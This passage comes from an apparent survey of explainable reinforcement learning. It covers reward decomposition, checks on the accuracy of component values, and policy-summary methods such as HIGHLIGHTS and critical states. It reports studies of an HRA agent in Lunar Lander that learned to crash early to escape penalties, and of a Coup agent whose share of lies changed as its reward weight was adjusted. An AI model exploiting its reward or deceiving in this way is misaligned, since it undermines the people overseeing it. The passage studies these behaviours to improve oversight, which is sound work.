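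$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

The first sum ensures that the updates can correct an initial error of any size, and the second ensures that they eventually become small enough for the estimates to settle. Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions.

Existing proofs show that the total converges, because drQ's updates summed over all the components give the ordinary Q-learning update. Convergence is harder to prove for the components, because the action that is best overall can keep changing early in training, and every change alters what each component should learn. Standard proofs rely on each update bringing the estimates closer, on average, to one fixed target. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that the components have no such target at first but do after a finite number of updates.

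The statement refers to a single optimal policy, and the component values can depend on which optimal policy it is. If the gold and the treasure were both worth 15, waiting would be worth 13.5 whichever the agent took next. An optimal policy could take either one, so the 13.5 could come entirely from the gold or entirely from the treasure.

A more serious limit is that the proof applies to agents that store their values in a table, where correcting one entry doesn't change the others. A neural network computes all its values from shared weights, so an update in one state also changes the values in others, and there may be no setting of the weights that gets every value right. A self-driving car also can't visit every possible traffic situation infinitely often, as the proof requires. Juozapaitis and colleagues extended drQ to deep Q-networks as drDQN and call the extension straightforward,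 but they give no proof for it.

Some evidence suggests that components are harder for a network to learn than a single total. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their simplest decomposed agent performed significantly worse than the same algorithm without decomposition, and they needed two modifications to close the gap. In Ant, a simulated walking-robot task, episodes rarely ended early, and when one did, the network made very large errors in predicting the component values. The researchers suggest that the version without decomposition may have suffered less because gains and losses partly cancel in the total.

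The same cancellation could hide errors in reward bars. If the car's network overestimated its progress value by 3 and underestimated its crash value by 3, the Q-value would still be right. The car would drive just as well, so nobody would find the mistake by looking at its score.

### Tests in Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

The best way to find such a mistake is to compare the learned values with exact ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues did this in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for a program to calculate the exact component values of any policy. It contains cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 points and two treasures worth 1 and 15. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. At successive points in training, the researchers calculated the exact component values of each agent's current greedy policy and measured their average difference from the learned ones.

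The difference between the learned values and those of the agent's own policy fell almost to zero for drDQN and decomposed SARSA, and both learned the best policy. HRA's values remained far from those of its own policy, and it failed at the task. In the square directly below a treasure, the HRA agent expected about the same treasure reward for every action, plus extra gold for the three actions that would not end the episode. It therefore kept moving into a wall until the episode ran out, like the agent that waits forever.

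SARSA's result is slightly surprising, since this agent still moved at random a tenth of the time in a world full of cliffs. Its error may have been small compared with HRA's.

I would not read much into drDQN's success here, though, as evidence about neural networks in general.

The networks had no hidden layer and one input for each square of the grid. Such a network amounts to a table, as van Seijen and colleagues note about a similar design of their own. The test therefore confirms the theorem in roughly the setting where it already applied.

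In Lunar Lander, where the networks did have a hidden layer, HRA's policy got steadily worse during training. The agent eventually learned to crash, either by flying out of the frame or by toppling over. Shortly before one crash, the RDX comparing doing nothing with firing the main engine showed that the agent was avoiding penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that optimising each component separately had led the agent to end its flights quickly to escape further penalties. Although the component values were inaccurate, they revealed what had gone wrong with the agent.

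The same agent's bars also showed that HRA gave large positive values to components that can only lose points, such as the penalty for high speed. No policy could produce such values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced them to Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the network's weights. Adam adapts the size of its steps during training, and early on this could push a penalty's value slightly above zero. The agent then used that value as part of the target for later updates, so the error grew.

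MacGlashan and colleagues, who also used Adam, saw a milder version with a different kind of agent. Once it had learned to land, its crash values drifted back and forth across zero, most noticeably when it learned from only its 20,000 most recent steps instead of a million. They corrected this by capping the crash target at zero and penalising the network for positive predictions. The agent learned to land equally well with or without the correction, so its performance would not have revealed the error.

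A positive value for a penalty is obviously wrong, but a reader can't see just by looking that a value of −5 should be −2. For tasks too large for exact calculation, MacGlashan and colleagues compared each component's predictions with the rewards the agent went on to collect. In Lunar Lander the two generally matched well, except for the landing bonus. This bonus arrives some time after touchdown, and the agent's observations stay the same during the wait, so the network could not predict how much longer the wait would be. When the researchers gave the network a measure of how long the lander had been still, the typical error over the last 25 steps of a landing fell from 5.61 to 1.05.

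This check covers only the actions an agent takes, but an RDX also needs accurate values for an action the agent rejected. In a simulator, a developer could check those values by forcing the rejected action once, letting the agent carry on as usual, recording the rewards, and repeating the process many times. Juozapaitis and colleagues report neither check for Lunar Lander, the source of their finding about shaping rewards.

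### Is reward decomposition faithful by design?

Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition represents an agent's decision model faithfully because it is part of that model. They contrast it with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a decision. Because these maps are computed after training, they argue, they may misrepresent what the agent learned. The agents in their study used HRA.

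The argument is right about how the agent chooses. An agent that takes the action with the highest sum decides by its component values, whichever rule it used to learn them. The HRA agent waits because 9 + 13.5 is more than 15. The explanation describes this calculation exactly. The RDX for waiting rather than taking the treasure is +9 for gold and −1.5 for treasure, and MSX+ consists of gold.

Most people, however, would read it as a forecast and conclude that the agent is waiting because it is going to get the gold, which it never will. Building the decomposition into training guarantees that the numbers determine the agent's choice, but their accuracy depends on the update rule and on how well the network has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly warn that value estimates represent "an agent's beliefs, not ground truth".

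In some agents, the component Q-values are less closely tied to the choice of action. Many algorithms train a separate network to pick the actions and use Q-values only to improve it. If that network does not yet reflect the latest Q-values, the agent may not take the action whose component values have the highest sum. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the connection is weaker still for methods that improve the policy directly from the rewards collected.

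### Changing the weight on lying

If a component matters to how an agent acts, removing it from the decision should change the agent's behaviour in the way its label suggests. The effect on a single choice is simple arithmetic, but the effect over whole games is harder to work out. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) tests the effect over whole games using the card game Coup. Each player starts with two hidden cards, which determine the actions that player may legally take, but players can lie about which cards they hold. Any opponent may challenge a claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card.

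The reward had four components: 10 points for winning, and 1 point each for a successful lie, a successful challenge and luring an opponent into a mistaken challenge. The agent multiplied each component value by a weight and added the results. During training the weight was 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, so the agent played only to win. It still learned a component value for lying, which predicted how much reward it would collect from successful lies while playing to win.

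Keane and colleagues varied the trained agent's weight on lying from −5 to 5, without further learning, and ran 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often. Setting the weight to 0, which removed the component, reduced the lying. Negative weights brought lying close to zero and hardly affected the win rate. The pattern was similar when each version of the agent played its hardest opponents.

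This is better evidence than a plausible-looking bar chart. Changing the weight on the values for lying had a consistent effect, so those values must have distinguished lies from honest moves fairly well. The small drop in wins also suggests that the agent did not depend heavily on lying to win. Keane and colleagues suspect that only a limited number of situations in Coup reward a lie, so a higher weight pushes the agent to lie in riskier ones.

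The experiment is less informative about whether the values were accurate. The agent had trained with a weight of 0 on the lying component, so Keane and colleagues were removing an incentive they had just added. Their convergence theorem covers only the weighted sum, and they state that it supports no conclusions about components with a weight of 0. The values were also estimates for a policy that played only to win. An agent that lies in 70% of its actions follows a different policy and will probably collect more reward from lying than those values predict.

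The result may also have a simpler explanation. The value of a lie includes the point the agent earns immediately if the lie succeeds, so subtracting a fixed amount from the value of every dishonest action might have worked nearly as well as using learned values. Keane and colleagues did not make that comparison. A stricter test would be to train an agent with all four components in its decisions, remove one component, and check whether the choices that change are the ones its MSXs had attributed to that component.

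## What if the reward has no labelled parts, or its timing matters?

Reward decomposition needs a reward that is the sum of parts people understand, and an agent that estimates a value for each action. The imaginary car meets both conditions. Many agents receive the reward as a single number with no named parts, and some never learn action values. Even with good labels, component values do not show when the rewards should arrive.

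### Games with only a win or a loss

Suppose an agent plays a board game without draws. It gains 1 point for winning, loses 1 for losing and earns nothing in between. Ignoring discounting, a move that leads to a win 70% of the time has a Q-value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a move that leads to a win 65% of the time has a Q-value of 0.3. The reward has only one component, so the reward bars are the Q-values and the RDX is the gap of 0.1. A user learns only that the agent prefers the first move because it expects to win more often, which they could have guessed without the explanation.

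Splitting the reward into a part for winning and a part for losing doesn't help. The first move is better by 0.05 on both, and the two differences will always be equal because each extra win means one fewer loss. A player would want to know what the move achieves on the board, and the reward contains nothing about that. The designer could add points for capturing pieces, but this might change how the agent plays. Another option is to build the Q-values from named predictions, as Lin, Lam and Fern did for their pole-balancing agent, but then someone has to decide which predictions matter.

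### Learning the parts from the total

In many video games an agent earns points for several different things but sees only the change in its score. A program could try to recover the parts from this total, but there are endless ways to split any total.

*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a grid where an agent gains 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. One could split every reward equally between two parts or put all of it in one. One could also add any function of the agent's position to one part and subtract it from the other. All these splits add up exactly to the original reward, but none explains anything, so a method needs another criterion for a good part.

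Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for parts that an agent can collect separately. Let $U_i^{\pi_j}(s)$ be the return from part $i$ when the agent follows the best policy for part $j$. Their method maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i}(s) - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j}(s)\right],$$

which is high when pursuing a part earns plenty of that part and little of the others. In practice they also weighted the first sum towards whichever part was closest to shrinking to nothing.

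Their first test was a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four parts, the method gave each corner its own part, and with two parts it divided the grid into halves. Training was unstable, and one run put all four corners into the same part. That run had a low $J$, so the researchers could train several times and keep the run with the highest $J$.

They then tried between two and eight parts on the Atari games Pacman, Seaquest and Assault. Almost every reward went to a single part. On a scale where 0 means an even split and 1 means that one part receives everything, the averages ranged from 0.94 to 0.995. But the parts mostly corresponded to regions of the screen, so reward bars based on them would show where the agent expects to score without showing what it expects to score for.

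The method also can't represent a trade-off within one step. It divides each reward into positive fractions, so every part has the same sign as the total. If the car gained 3 points for progress and lost 1 for fuel, the method could split the resulting 2 points into 1.5 and 0.5, but not into +3 and −1. It also has to restart the environment repeatedly from chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but impossible on a road.

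RD2 uses a different criterion. Each part should depend on as few features of the state as possible, and on features that the other parts don't use. The network learns a mask for each part, which hides the features that part ignores. If $r_i$ is the predicted reward for part $i$ and $s_i$ is what its mask leaves of the state, the network minimises

$$\alpha\left(r - \sum_i r_i\right)^2 + \beta \sum_i H(s_i) - \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} H(s_i \mid s_j).$$

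Here $H(s_i)$ is the amount of information in $s_i$, $H(s_i \mid s_j)$ is the amount in $s_i$ that is not in $s_j$, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The first term makes the parts add up to the full reward, the second keeps them simple and the third keeps them different.

This worked very well on the treasure grid, where the network learned to separate the two parts of the reward from totals alone. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total reward was 0, but the network predicted 1.92 for one part and −1.84 for the other. When nothing happened, the total was also 0, and the network predicted 0.11 and −0.15.

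The results on Atari games were less clean. In Gopher, a farmer earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for hitting a gopher. Lin, Yang and colleagues describe one part of the reward as attending to the ground and the other to the gopher. In their examples, however, the ground part received about a quarter of the reward for hitting a gopher (0.21 and 0.24), which was more than it received for filling a hole (0.12 and 0.11). Labelling the ground part's reward bar "filling holes" would therefore be quite misleading. This matters less for their own purpose of making agents learn faster, which RD2 achieved.

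Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar approach specifically for explanations. Their masks have four aims:

- The features they keep should stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the score display.
- These features should be sufficient to predict the reward.
- There should be few of them.
- The masks for different parts should overlap as little as possible.

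A person sees the masks over the game screen, next to the component values, and so learns how large each value is and which objects it depends on.

One version of the method, R-Mask, has to learn the reward's parts itself. In a Gopher example where the agent earned both rewards at once, R-Mask predicted 0.827 and 0.199, close to the true 0.8 and 0.15. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks for ghosts and power pills often looked alike, probably because Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating a power pill. When the agent saw only what the masks kept, it chose the same action 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, so the highlighted features were not always enough to reproduce its decision.

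R-Mask does not label the reward parts it finds. Lu and colleagues worked out by inspection which part corresponded to the gopher, which they could do because they already knew how Gopher awards points. Someone who didn't know would have to guess from examples, and might attach a plausible label to a mixture. They leave a user study for future work. The method also assumes that there are several kinds of reward. With only one, they write, the main challenge would be to give the discovered factors any meaning, so the method leaves the board-game agent unexplained.

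### Reading the parts off the code

A developer who has the reward's source code can get its parts from the code instead of inferring them from examples. *TalkToAgent* has GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, rewrite this code to return each part separately with a short name. If the new code fails to run, another copy of the model suggests a correction.

The researchers tried the system on an agent that controls two pumps connected to four water tanks. The agent has to keep the two lower tanks at target levels without changing the pumps abruptly. Its reward at time $t$ is

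$$r_t = -\left[100\,e_{1,t}^2 + 100\,e_{2,t}^2 + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert^2\right],$$

where $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are the errors in the two levels and $u_t$ is the pair of pump settings. To explain an action, the system runs a simulation from that action onwards and records each part at every step. In one example, the agent first reduced the error in the second tank, at some cost in pump changes, and then brought both tanks closer to their targets. This works without retraining and even for agents whose actions come from a separate policy network.

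The reported accuracy of about 97% is for a different task, matching 90 questions to the right type of explanation. GPT-4.1 succeeded 96.6% of the time without examples in its instructions and 97.5% with them. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which fit more than one type. The reported failures are from a third task, writing alternative controllers for the pumps, where the system often got stuck on recurring errors without the correction step.

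The researchers did not measure how often the model splits a reward correctly. The tank reward would be an easy test anyway, because it is already written as a sum of three terms. A developer could check that the new parts add up to the original reward in every state, which would catch arithmetic errors but not a misleading name for a part.

The simulation step follows an earlier method that generates the most probable future. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object that this method may neglect a large share of possible outcomes. If overtaking led to a crash 5% of the time, the most probable future would contain no crash, so the crash bar would be empty. Averaging over many simulated futures would solve this problem.

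### Splitting a value by time

Two actions can promise the same rewards at different times. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. Both routes earn 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted rewards are:

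| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The drone prefers to fly down only because the coins arrive sooner. If the chest were worth about 4.33 points, the two Q-values would be equal and wouldn't show the difference in timing.

Ruggeri and colleagues combine this split with reward components. If $R_{c,h}^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the reward expected from component $c$ exactly $h$ steps ahead, then

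$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h R_{c,h}^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Summing over time gives the ordinary component values, and summing over components gives rows like those in the table. The method, Temporal Policy Decomposition, can also predict the probability of an event, such as refuelling, at each step.

The method does this by learning the total reward to expect over the next step, the next two steps and so on, up to some limit. Subtracting the nine-step total from the ten-step total gives the reward expected at the tenth step. The method can learn these totals even for actions the agent would not choose.

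In their test, a simulated taxi had to pick up a passenger and deliver them without running out of fuel. Each move used one unit of fuel, and traffic blocked 10% of moves. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely collect the passenger after four or five steps and arrive after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and collect the passenger from step 18 onwards. The charts showed this threshold between 9 and 10 units, and also that the taxi with 10 units risked running out. The researchers suggest that a designer could respond by adjusting the penalty for failure.

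Because the task was small, they could compare the predicted probabilities with exact ones. The mean squared errors were all below 0.001, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest error for each type of event, averaged over ten runs, was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it rejected. An explanation of why the taxi rejected an action could therefore occasionally be badly wrong.

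Timing can also explain why two actions have nearly the same component value. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to predict each of their next 40 rewards separately, with little effect on their scores. In one state of Seaquest, a submarine game, they compared firing with doing nothing. The predicted reward came slightly earlier for firing, and after that the predictions were the same. An RDX would show only a small advantage for firing. The split by time suggests that the advantage is small because the agent would probably fire a moment later anyway.

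This makes the explanation longer. Four components over 30 steps make 120 numbers for each action, and neither group tested whether people can use such charts. Stopping after 30 steps may also omit much of the Q-value. With rewards between −1 and 1, the omitted part can be as large as $\gamma^{30}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.4 for a discount factor of 0.9 but 74 for a factor of 0.99.

### Agents without action values

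Many language models learn by reinforcement without estimating the value of an action. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO, a common algorithm for this, does not need a value model. The language model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and a program scores each complete response. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

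There are no Q-values to decompose here, but the score itself often has parts, such as correctness, format and length. A developer can calculate an advantage for each part $k$ of response $j$:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

These numbers show in which ways a response was better or worse than the others in its group. They help explain what training rewarded, but not why the finished model chose a particular word.

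Reward parts are usually added up first, which loses this information. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO can't distinguish two sets of rewards with the same weighted sum. Suppose correctness and good formatting earn 1 point each, and one response is correct but badly formatted while another is wrong but well formatted. Both total 1, so both have an advantage of 0. Calculated separately, the advantages are 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for format in the first response, and the reverse in the second.

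Liu and colleagues calculate the advantages separately before adding them, in order to improve training. Each part is divided by its own spread, so in a chart of these numbers, a length reward that hardly varies can look as important as a correctness reward that varies a lot. The weights on the parts are not a reliable guide either, because Liu and colleagues found that training often improves the easiest reward whatever its weight. One remedy is to give the easy reward only if the response also does well on the hard one, but then a length reward of 0 could mean that the response was too long or that it was wrong.

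Most of these methods also give no separate account of each step. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) trains a model with seven reward components, which it combines into one number for the whole response. It then spreads this number over the words using weights that do not estimate each word's contribution. Robot training provides more detail when it estimates an advantage at every step. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) keeps a separate advantage for each component and scales them all by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. These advantages still describe only the actions the robot took.

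A developer could estimate component values for a word and its alternative by scoring many continuations of each, though this would take a lot of computation. But the language model does not use such values to select a word, so the estimates would predict the results of the selection without showing how the model made it.

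## How does a policy summary choose which moments to show?

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so someone still has to choose which decisions to look at. A policy summary chooses them automatically and shows them to the viewer, often as a short video.

Amir and Amir define the task as choosing, from recordings of an agent at work, a set of clips

$$T = \langle t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k \rangle.$$

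Each clip consists of $l$ consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. Clips take longer to watch than single states, but they provide context, without which an action often means little. For example, a viewer learns almost nothing from watching a self-driving car for one second. The designer fixes the number of clips, $k$, in advance because viewers have limited time and attention. Alternatively, the designer can look for the shortest summary that covers the agent's situations well enough.

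Amir and Amir mention three considerations for judging whether a moment is worth showing: how much the choice of action matters, how much the moment differs from others in the summary, and how often the agent encounters it. Their basic algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, uses only the first.

### How HIGHLIGHTS works

HIGHLIGHTS gives every state a score for importance, which is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values there:

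$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Amir and Amir illustrate the idea with a car. In a city, taking this turning or the next may make little difference to the arrival time, so the choice is unimportant, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. The score comes from earlier research on agents that teach other agents, where it helped the teacher decide when advice was worth giving.

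The algorithm then works as follows, with the settings that Amir and Amir used for the game Ms. Pac-Man:

1. Run the agent in a simulator for 50 games, always keeping the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. At each step, calculate the importance of the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add this state. If it already has five, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, which it replaces.
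4. Let the game continue for 10 more steps and save the 40 steps in memory as the clip. The clip therefore shows 29 steps before the important state and 10 after it.
5. Consider no new state until 50 steps after the last one added, so that the clips don't overlap.

The viewer ends up with 200 steps of play from 50 games.

HIGHLIGHTS makes these choices while the simulation is running, which saves time and memory but makes the summary depend on the order of events. Suppose a ghost is closing in on Pac-Man, and importance climbs from 20 to 90 over 15 steps. If 20 is enough to enter the summary, the algorithm adds that state and then skips the one that scores 90, because it falls within the gap. The clip ends five steps before the most important moment. HIGHLIGHTS therefore doesn't always find the five most important states. A version that works from saved recordings could rank all the states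 before choosing any, and Amir and Amir note that their algorithm is easy to adapt to do this. Septon and colleagues did extract their summaries from saved recordings.

### Avoiding near-duplicates

The most important states are often very similar. Suppose a three-clip summary of the car contains two near-misses while overtaking, which score 9 and 8, and a motorway exit, which scores 4. If the car has another near-miss that scores 7, HIGHLIGHTS replaces the exit with it, and the viewer sees three near-misses.

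Amir and Amir's second algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes only the comparison in step 3. It finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one and compares the importance of those two. The new near-miss would have to be more important than one of the earlier near-misses, and it isn't, so the exit stays in the summary. The method needs a measure of how similar two states are. If a list of numbers describes each state, the ordinary geometric distance between the lists works, and Septon and colleagues used it for their Pac-Man agents.

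However, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does not guarantee variety. In the example, both of the original near-misses remain. If the car then came to roadworks that scored 6 and looked most like the exit, the roadworks would replace the exit, although the viewer would lose less if either near-miss were dropped instead.

A different rule handles this case better. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare the whole set of clips whenever a new one arrives. Out of the $k+1$ candidates, they keep the $k$ clips with the highest value of

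$$\max_{i \neq j} d(s_i,s_j) \times \min_{i \neq j} d(s_i,s_j),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two highlighted states. Two near-misses that look almost the same would make the smallest distance almost zero, so this rule would tend to drop one of them and keep both the exit and the roadworks.

### Best minus worst, or best minus second best

HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the worst Q-value from the best, but one could also subtract the second best. The two scores can rank the same states in opposite orders. Here is the car behind the lorry again, together with an invented state in which it approaches its motorway exit:

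| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the lorry | Overtake 6, follow 5, brake 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Motorway exit | Take the exit 6, stay in lane 2, brake 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Behind the lorry, the car has two good options and one bad one. At the exit, it has one good option and loses a lot by choosing any other. Ranking moments by the difference in value between the best and worst options puts the lorry first, because this measures how much the car could lose by making the worst possible mistake. If the second-best option replaces the worst in that calculation, the exit comes first by a wide margin, because the difference is now what the car would lose by making even the smallest mistake.

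The first score can fail to distinguish between states when an agent has actions it would never use. Suppose the car could also reverse, with a Q-value of −20 in both states. Best minus worst would then be 26 in both, while best minus second best would still be 1 and 4. Amir and Amir recognise this weakness and suggest that their score may not make sense where many actions are available. The weakness mattered less in their version of Ms. Pac-Man, which offered at most four moves.

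Septon and colleagues' agents had nine actions in that game: four straight moves, four diagonal moves and standing still. The diagonal moves are redundant because the game converts them into straight ones. The agents often ignored such actions completely, and the actions' Q-values were always low. One of them would usually have been the worst action, so the gap between the best and worst Q-values would have shown little about the real choice. Septon and colleagues therefore used the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, following earlier work by Huber and colleagues. They kept the original best-minus-worst score for their highway agents, which had only five actions.

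The second score can also miss important states when actions are redundant. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the car might avoid an accident equally well by braking or swerving. With Q-values of 6 for braking, 6 for swerving and −50 for carrying on, the best value minus the second best is 0, so the state would never enter a summary. The second score suited the Pac-Man agents because they had learned low values for the actions they didn't need, but it would fail in the same way if two redundant actions both had accurate, high values.

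### Dangers the agent has not learned

Both scores depend on the agent's own Q-values. If the car has never learned that pedestrians matter, its values when one steps out might be 6 for carrying on, 5.9 for braking and 5.8 for swerving. The importance of that state is 0.2 by the first score and 0.1 by the second, so the summary would leave out the moment that a passenger most needs to see. I think this is the method's most serious weakness, because the clips it selects show situations where the agent has learned that something is at stake. A viewer could easily overestimate the agent as a result.

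Amir and Amir point out that weak agents in particular may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. Even a well-trained agent's Q-values can be inaccurate. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, which can overestimate component values. HIGHLIGHTS calculates importance from the sum of those values, so an error in the reward bars can also affect which states the viewer sees.

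Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents. This would help if at least one of the other agents had learned about pedestrians and the scores were on a comparable scale. They also suggest scoring whole clips instead of single states.

Amir and colleagues suggest basing importance on human judgement by asking many people to program their own strategy for the task into a ready-made agent. If most of the programs treat a pedestrian in the road as a separate case, this is good evidence that people consider it important, whatever the trained agent's Q-values are. The drawback is that someone has to find those people and analyse their programs for every new task.

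### Rare states crowd out ordinary ones

Even with perfect Q-values, a summary of the most important states is an unrepresentative sample of an agent's behavior. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the five states with the highest importance scores from 50 games, however unusual they are. Running more simulations makes the sample more extreme because rare events have more chances to occur. Septon and colleagues chose eight states from 2,000 drives. If these drives lasted up to 80 steps, as in training, the eight states came from as many as 160,000. Someone who watches eight emergencies in a row may conclude that the car is always in trouble, or that it handles emergencies very well, and still not know how it drives in normal conditions.

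Amir and Amir are concerned that people will give too much or too little weight to particular events, and recommend telling them how likely each state is. A caption such as "once in 400 drives" would be a simple way to do this. Amir and colleagues add that a summary could favour states the agent meets often, or cover as many kinds of situation as possible. Their example is a search-and-rescue robot. If the clips were chosen by importance alone, they might mostly show the robot avoiding being trapped in a collapse. With better coverage, they would also show how it copes with fire, poor visibility, and victims who are spread out.

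A summary can show only a few clips, so these aims trade off against each other. Amir and colleagues expect the right balance to depend on what the viewer wants to do. An operator looking for a robot's blind spots may benefit most from seeing important states, while someone choosing between two robots may learn more from situations where the robots act differently.

### Critical states

In his survey, Saulières counts 13 works that summarise a policy with sequences, as HIGHLIGHTS does, and eight that use single critical states. In one of the eight, *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue that a robot's next action matters a great deal in a few states but hardly at all in most, and that a person who has seen those few will know when to trust the robot.

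Their preferred score compares the best action with the average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This is how much the agent would expect to lose by choosing at random for one step. It comes to 2 behind the lorry and about 2.8 at the motorway exit, so the exit ranks first. With the reversing action included, the scores rise to 8 and about 8.6. The order stays the same, but the one terrible action now accounts for most of both scores.

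Huang and colleagues also tried a score based on how random the policy is, which needs no Q-values. A state counts as critical if the agent almost always picks the same action there. This works only if training encourages the agent to act randomly wherever the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, the agent may pick one action with near certainty everywhere, which would make every state critical. They used a training method that rewards randomness but still found the Q-value score more reliable, because a policy can learn to appear random without any real effect on what happens.

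To avoid showing near-duplicates, one study recorded 10,000 steps of driving and took the most critical 10%. It then sorted these 1,000 states into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical one from each group.

Huang and colleagues hope that viewers can learn from what is missing. If the pictures show the car stopping for red lights and for people on crossings, but never for someone crossing elsewhere, a passenger might infer that the car does not treat this situation as critical and be ready to take over. This inference is hard for the passenger to make. It is also risky because the viewer sees only ten of the 1,000 critical states, and a danger missing from those ten may be among the other 990.

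Huang and colleagues' first user study suggests that people are not very good at judging an agent from its critical states. The study gave 72 participants information about an agent that played Pong, and most of them saw a hand-picked set of critical states with at most one error. When the agent took a wrong action in a critical state, trust fell sharply. When a critical state was missing, participants trusted the agent about as much as when the set was correct. They were slightly more inclined to take control at critical moments if the set had a missing or an unnecessary state, but the evidence for this was weak ($p = 0.11$). Huang and colleagues suggest that people may give an agent the benefit of the doubt in such a simple game.

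A second study, with 60 participants, had better results. It used two driving policies, one of which had trained for less time and failed in a few simple traffic situations. The weaker policy crashed once every 640 steps and the stronger once every 700. Participants saw ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute recording of each policy, and then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy than from the stronger one. Their trust ratings also favoured the stronger policy, but not significantly. The study was small, but it shows that well-chosen moments can help people notice a difference between policies with similar crash rates.

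Huang and colleagues also suspect that people should not trust an agent whose critical states make no sense, even if it performs very well, because it has probably not understood the task and will fail in unfamiliar situations. They did not test this.

### Frequent, uncertain and favourable moments

Sequeira and Gervasio think that importance is too narrow a criterion. They look for four kinds of interesting moment:

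- States that the agent visits unusually often or unusually rarely.
- States where it nearly always takes the same action, or where its choices vary a lot.
- Favourable and unfavourable states, whose value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state that can come next.
- The most likely route from an unfavourable state to a favourable one.

For the second kind, they measure how evenly the agent spreads its choices over $N$ actions:

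$$-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of visits on which it took action $a$. The result is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it takes every action equally often. An agent that divides its choices equally between two of four actions gets 0.5.

The first two kinds need only counts of what the agent did, so they can select a state even if the agent's Q-values for it are badly wrong. They aren't guaranteed to select the dangerous one, though. The other two, like importance, depend on the agent's estimates.

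The researchers tested these criteria with three agents that played Frogger, a game where a frog crosses a road and then a river. The Optimized agent played well. The High-vision agent detected cars from so far away that it became overcautious. The Fear-water agent had received such a large penalty for dying in the river that it never tried to cross. Each of 77 participants watched summaries of all three, made in six of eleven possible ways, and judged where each player needed more practice. The researchers compared the answers with where the agents actually died, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference:

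| Clips in the summary | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable states only | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Unfavourable states only | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Half favourable, half unfavourable | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Clips of favourable moments misled people about the High-vision agent's difficulties, and clips of unfavourable moments misled them about the best agent's. Mixing the two made judgements of the best agent even less accurate. The mixture of frequent and infrequent states worked well for two agents and was the least bad for the third, which is a good result for a method that does not use Q-values.

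However, the measure leaves out lives lost by running out of moves, which is how the High-vision agent lost 70% of its lives. Each type of summary also had at most six clips, so other clips of the same type might have produced different answers.

### Choosing examples that teach

All the methods so far pick moments that seem interesting in themselves. Machine teaching starts from the viewer and picks the examples from which that viewer could best work out the rest of the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the aim as

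$$\max_{T}\ \rho\left(\hat{\pi}(T,M),\ \pi\right) \quad \text{such that} \quad |T| = k.$$

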